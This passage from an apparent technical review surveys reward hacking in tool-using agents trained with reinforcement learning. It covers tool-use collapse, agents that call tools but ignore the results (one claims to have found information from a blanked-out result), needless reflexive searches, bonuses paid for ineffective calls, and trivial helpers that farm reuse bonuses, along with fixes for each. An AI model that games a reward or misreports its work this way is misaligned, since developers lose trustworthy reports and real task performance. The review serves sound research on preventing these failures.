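The developers fixed the reward by giving no efficiency points for zero calls, cutting the efficiency weight to 0.1, and adding a 0.1 bonus for making at least one call. The table shows the reward for a correct answer with fully consistent reasoning.

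| Tool calls | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | less than 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 8 | lowest | 0.90 |

The collapse did not recur, and the reward rose more steadily. But the new formula has the opposite fault of rewarding needless calls. One adds 0.2, and eight still earn more than none. According to the paper's text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, in which case one call raises the average reward as long as it lowers accuracy by less than a fifth. The printed formula has no such rule, and if training followed the formula, one call would raise the average reward even if it lowered accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. *S1-VL* does not report how many needless calls the agent made after the repair.

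The collapse might have happened even without the scoring error. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) continued training an agent that already knew how to zoom into pictures, using 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. It rewarded only correct answers and left out attempts that exceeded the step limit, to avoid penalising long ones. The share of attempts that used the zoom still fell to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. A reward that neither favours nor penalises calling a tool can evidently be enough to cause the collapse, perhaps because each call makes the attempt longer and adds another chance of error.

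Whether the loss of tool use matters depends on the task. Kim and colleagues trained another agent that could never zoom, and it reached 58.1%. This was 1.1 points below the agent that could zoom, which hardly used the tool by the end. They suggest that zooming early in training exposed that agent to more varied attempts, from which it learned to reason better without the tool. Such a small difference between two training runs is weak evidence for this explanation. The result does show that developers shouldn't treat falling tool use as a failure without also checking accuracy.

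### Results that never reach the answer

An agent can also call a tool and earn a high reward even though its reasoning doesn't depend on the tool's output. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and studies it in research agents that answer questions from web searches, web pages, documents and a knowledge graph. The standard reward for such agents covers the format of the calls and the correctness of the answer. It includes no bonus for making a call, so this is not strictly a gamed bonus, but here too the agent can make a call without using the result.

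In one test, the researchers replaced the text of a tool's result with the word "content". An agent trained on the standard reward still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. The researchers describe this as a consistent pattern, but they give only one example and don't report how often it happened. They also found that an agent with the larger set of tools sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that reads whole pages. This is weaker evidence of hacking, since an agent could favour web search because the short extracts it returns are often enough.

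The fix requires the agent to declare after each result whether it was helpful and, if so, to cite the passages it will use. The reward then has three equally weighted parts.

1. A program checks that the declaration is complete and that the cited passages exist.
2. The program replaces cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the model's probability of declaring the result helpful falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent had declared the result unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise instead.
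3. A language model judges whether the cited passages support the final answer. As the agent improves, this part shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

Across seven sets of questions, the resulting agent beat one trained with the same tools on the standard reward by an average of 7.2 points when a language model graded the answers, and by 4.6 points on a score based on word overlap. The second figure is safer because language-model grades were also part of the training reward. The new agent had first learned from examples written by GPT-5, so the rewards may not account for the whole gain, although after training on those examples alone it scored well below the standard-reward agent.

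The replacement test measures only whether the declaration depends on the passages. The model could still answer from memory, and the judge would approve the answer if the passages happened to support it.

Agents can develop a habit of making useless tool calls even when the calls earn no reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. They rewarded only correct answers. In some training runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant label, such as "[REFERENCE]" or a made-up web index number. They then tested the agents on mathematics problems with the label attached.

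An agent that searches needlessly and still gets the right answer earns the full reward, so nothing in training discourages the search. The researchers therefore had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call. The agent lost 0.5 if a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the web index label.

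| Training | Attempts with a search, label present (%) | Attempts with a search, no label (%) | Accuracy, label present (%) | Accuracy, no label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no label | 1.5 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| label on factual questions | 40.1 | 0.9 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| same, with the necessity penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 92.8 | 88.8 |

The label raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points, and the penalty removed this effect. The penalty also brought the effect to within 0.3 points of zero for two other labels and for harder mathematics problems. Each test question appeared both with and without the label, so differences between questions can't explain the effect. Accuracy was also higher with the penalty, so needless searches were probably lowering it somewhat.

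The habit of calling a tool reflexively formed only when the agent had learned to use that tool well. When mathematics problems carried labels that suggested Python code, the agent made little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics barely changed. An agent could therefore become more prone to reflexive calls as it gets better with a tool, which is a problem for any scheme that stops checking once the agent performs well.

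The judge that decides whether a tool call was necessary gets the question, the name of the tool and the input, but not the result or what the agent did with it. It would therefore pass a search that the question required even if the agent ignored the result, which is the behaviour Ma, Huang and colleagues were trying to prevent. The penalty is also large enough that a correct answer with two calls the judge considers unnecessary scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. If the judge wrongly flagged legitimate searches, the agent could learn to guess.

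### A bonus that fails without being gamed

An agent may use tools more without getting better results even if it hasn't found a loophole. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent can click and type based on screenshots, or call tools that change a document directly, for example by replacing text throughout a spreadsheet. Before training, it called a tool in only 55 of 309 tasks, although a suitable tool existed for 230 of them.

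The researchers added a bonus of 0.1 to the advantage of each step with a successful tool call. To limit gaming, they gave the bonus only once per attempt for the same call with the same inputs, and gave none for calls that only read information. But the bonus did not depend on whether the task succeeded, and it was larger than the task outcome's contribution to a typical step's advantage, which was only about 0.07. In a failed attempt, a step that earned the bonus would therefore still have an advantage of about +0.03, and training would make the call more likely.

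In spreadsheet tasks, tool use rose from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 updates, and it stayed high (0.29) when the agent always chose its most probable action. Accuracy didn't rise with tool use, and none of the 48 tasks held out of training went from failure to lasting success.

Between 98% and 100% of the agent's tool calls ran without an error, but calls to tools with complicated inputs achieved nothing. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 file-format conversion calls had the intended effect. In a typical failure, a search pattern matched no text, but the server still reported success, so the agent received the bonus.

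This agent also earned a bonus for calls that had no effect, but it evidently didn't know how to fill in the tools' inputs. Training it to imitate its better attempts raised tool use without improving accuracy, and so did adding documentation for the tools to the prompt, which involves no reward. Rewarding only calls that changed the document would have stopped the undeserved bonuses, but it would have taught the agent nothing about these tools because there were no successful calls to reinforce.

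This suggests that a practical way to tell the two problems apart is to close the loophole and see whether performance improves. In the software-repair experiment, penalising empty commands raised success by 6.6 points, so the agent already had the ability but wasn't using it. Fan and colleagues' agent lacked the ability, and they propose teaching it with verified examples from stronger models, much as SAGE's agent first learned from Claude.

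More tool use would not necessarily have been better. Making the tools available without any training raised accuracy by 4.0 points for this reasoning model, but lowered it by 5.9 points for a version of the same model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

### Paying only for success, up to a limit

Many developers give a tool bonus only when the task succeeds, as SAGE does with its bonus for reuse. An agent then gets nothing for calling tools in failed attempts, but it can still collect the bonus by making needless calls in attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

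Kim and colleagues examined a bonus of this kind on their questions about spatial arrangement. It pays when the answer is correct and the agent zoomed in at least once. They also examined a bonus that pays for zooming only while the agent zooms in fewer than a target share of its attempts at a question. They report that such bonuses greatly increased tool use but improved accuracy only marginally. The agent's attempts also became more repetitive, as they did when only correct answers earned a reward. The highest accuracy came from adding a term that rewards variety in what the model writes, even though tool use then declined.

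Giving the bonus only on success removed one way of gaming it, but didn't make the number of calls a good target. The result also weakens the case for rewarding a behaviour just because it seems to be disappearing.

A cap on the bonus limits how far the agent can push the number. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, use both guards for an agent that searches the web, often for a long time, because a slightly different wording can turn up entirely different pages. If $y$ is the judged correctness of the answer, between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of tool calls, the reward before penalties is

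$$0.9\,y\,\big(1 + \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\big)$$

A wrong answer gets no reward, however many searches came before it. For a fully correct answer, each of the first 30 calls adds 0.0045, up to a maximum bonus of 0.135. Each repetition that a program detects in the text reduces the reward by 0.05, which cancels the bonus from 11 calls.

The cap leaves agents a moderate incentive to make unnecessary calls. An agent that makes 30 additional calls receives 15% more reward for every correct answer, so the calls raise its average reward unless they reduce accuracy by more than about 13% in relative terms, for example from 60% to below 52%.

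The cap also protects less than it appears to, because this training method, like standard GRPO, divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies even small differences in bonuses. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy question are fully correct, but eight use 5 calls and receive a reward of 0.9225, while the other eight use 15 calls and receive 0.9675. Their advantages are then about −1 and +1, which pushes the agent towards more calls as strongly as training usually pushes it towards correct answers.

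Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus, so there is no direct evidence on whether it helped or did harm. The trained agent answered more questions than the original model on all three benchmarks, for example 59.8% against 51.1% on XBench, but the ablations cover only context size and how the agent discards old search results. Nong and colleagues mention reward hacking as a reason for the success condition but don't report observing it.

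The agent's behaviour gives only a hint. It averaged 54.9 calls per question, far more than the 30 that the bonus covers, and it can't have made the extra calls to collect the bonus. An agent trained with the same bonus averaged 29.5 calls when the program kept all old search results in the context, so the number of calls depended heavily on something other than the reward.

### Which guards would catch a trivial helper

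SAGE already has the two most common safeguards. It gives the reuse bonus only on success and at most once for each task that uses a skill. Neither stops an agent from collecting the bonus with the email helper, because the helper leaves the success rate unchanged and a single call is enough to earn it.

A list of forbidden patterns, like the one for empty commands, could exclude single-line functions and functions that only return the result of one API call. This would make the rule in SAGE's prompt part of the reward and require almost no extra compute. It would catch the crudest helpers, but an agent could still get past it by adding a few pointless lines, and the list might also exclude useful short functions.

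The necessity test would have to change to work for saved functions. A web search can supply facts that the model doesn't have, so a judge can reasonably ask whether the agent could have answered without one. A saved function is hardly ever necessary, because the agent can write the same code again. A judge following the original definition would therefore penalise good and bad functions alike. It would instead need to estimate how much work the function saved, which is harder to judge from the text of a call.

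Replacing a call's result to see what changes can expose a call whose result the agent ignores, but it can't establish that the call was worth making, so it wouldn't catch the helper either. If a program altered the email address that the helper returned, the login would fail, which shows that the agent depends on the function's output. But the agent would have managed equally well with one line of new code.

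The measured bonus proposed earlier addresses that by comparing chains with and without the library. The email helper doesn't change the success rate, so it would earn nothing on average. A function that only saves steps would also earn nothing from the comparison, but the small penalty per step discussed earlier would reward it. That penalty wouldn't reward the email helper, which replaces one line within a step the agent has to take anyway.
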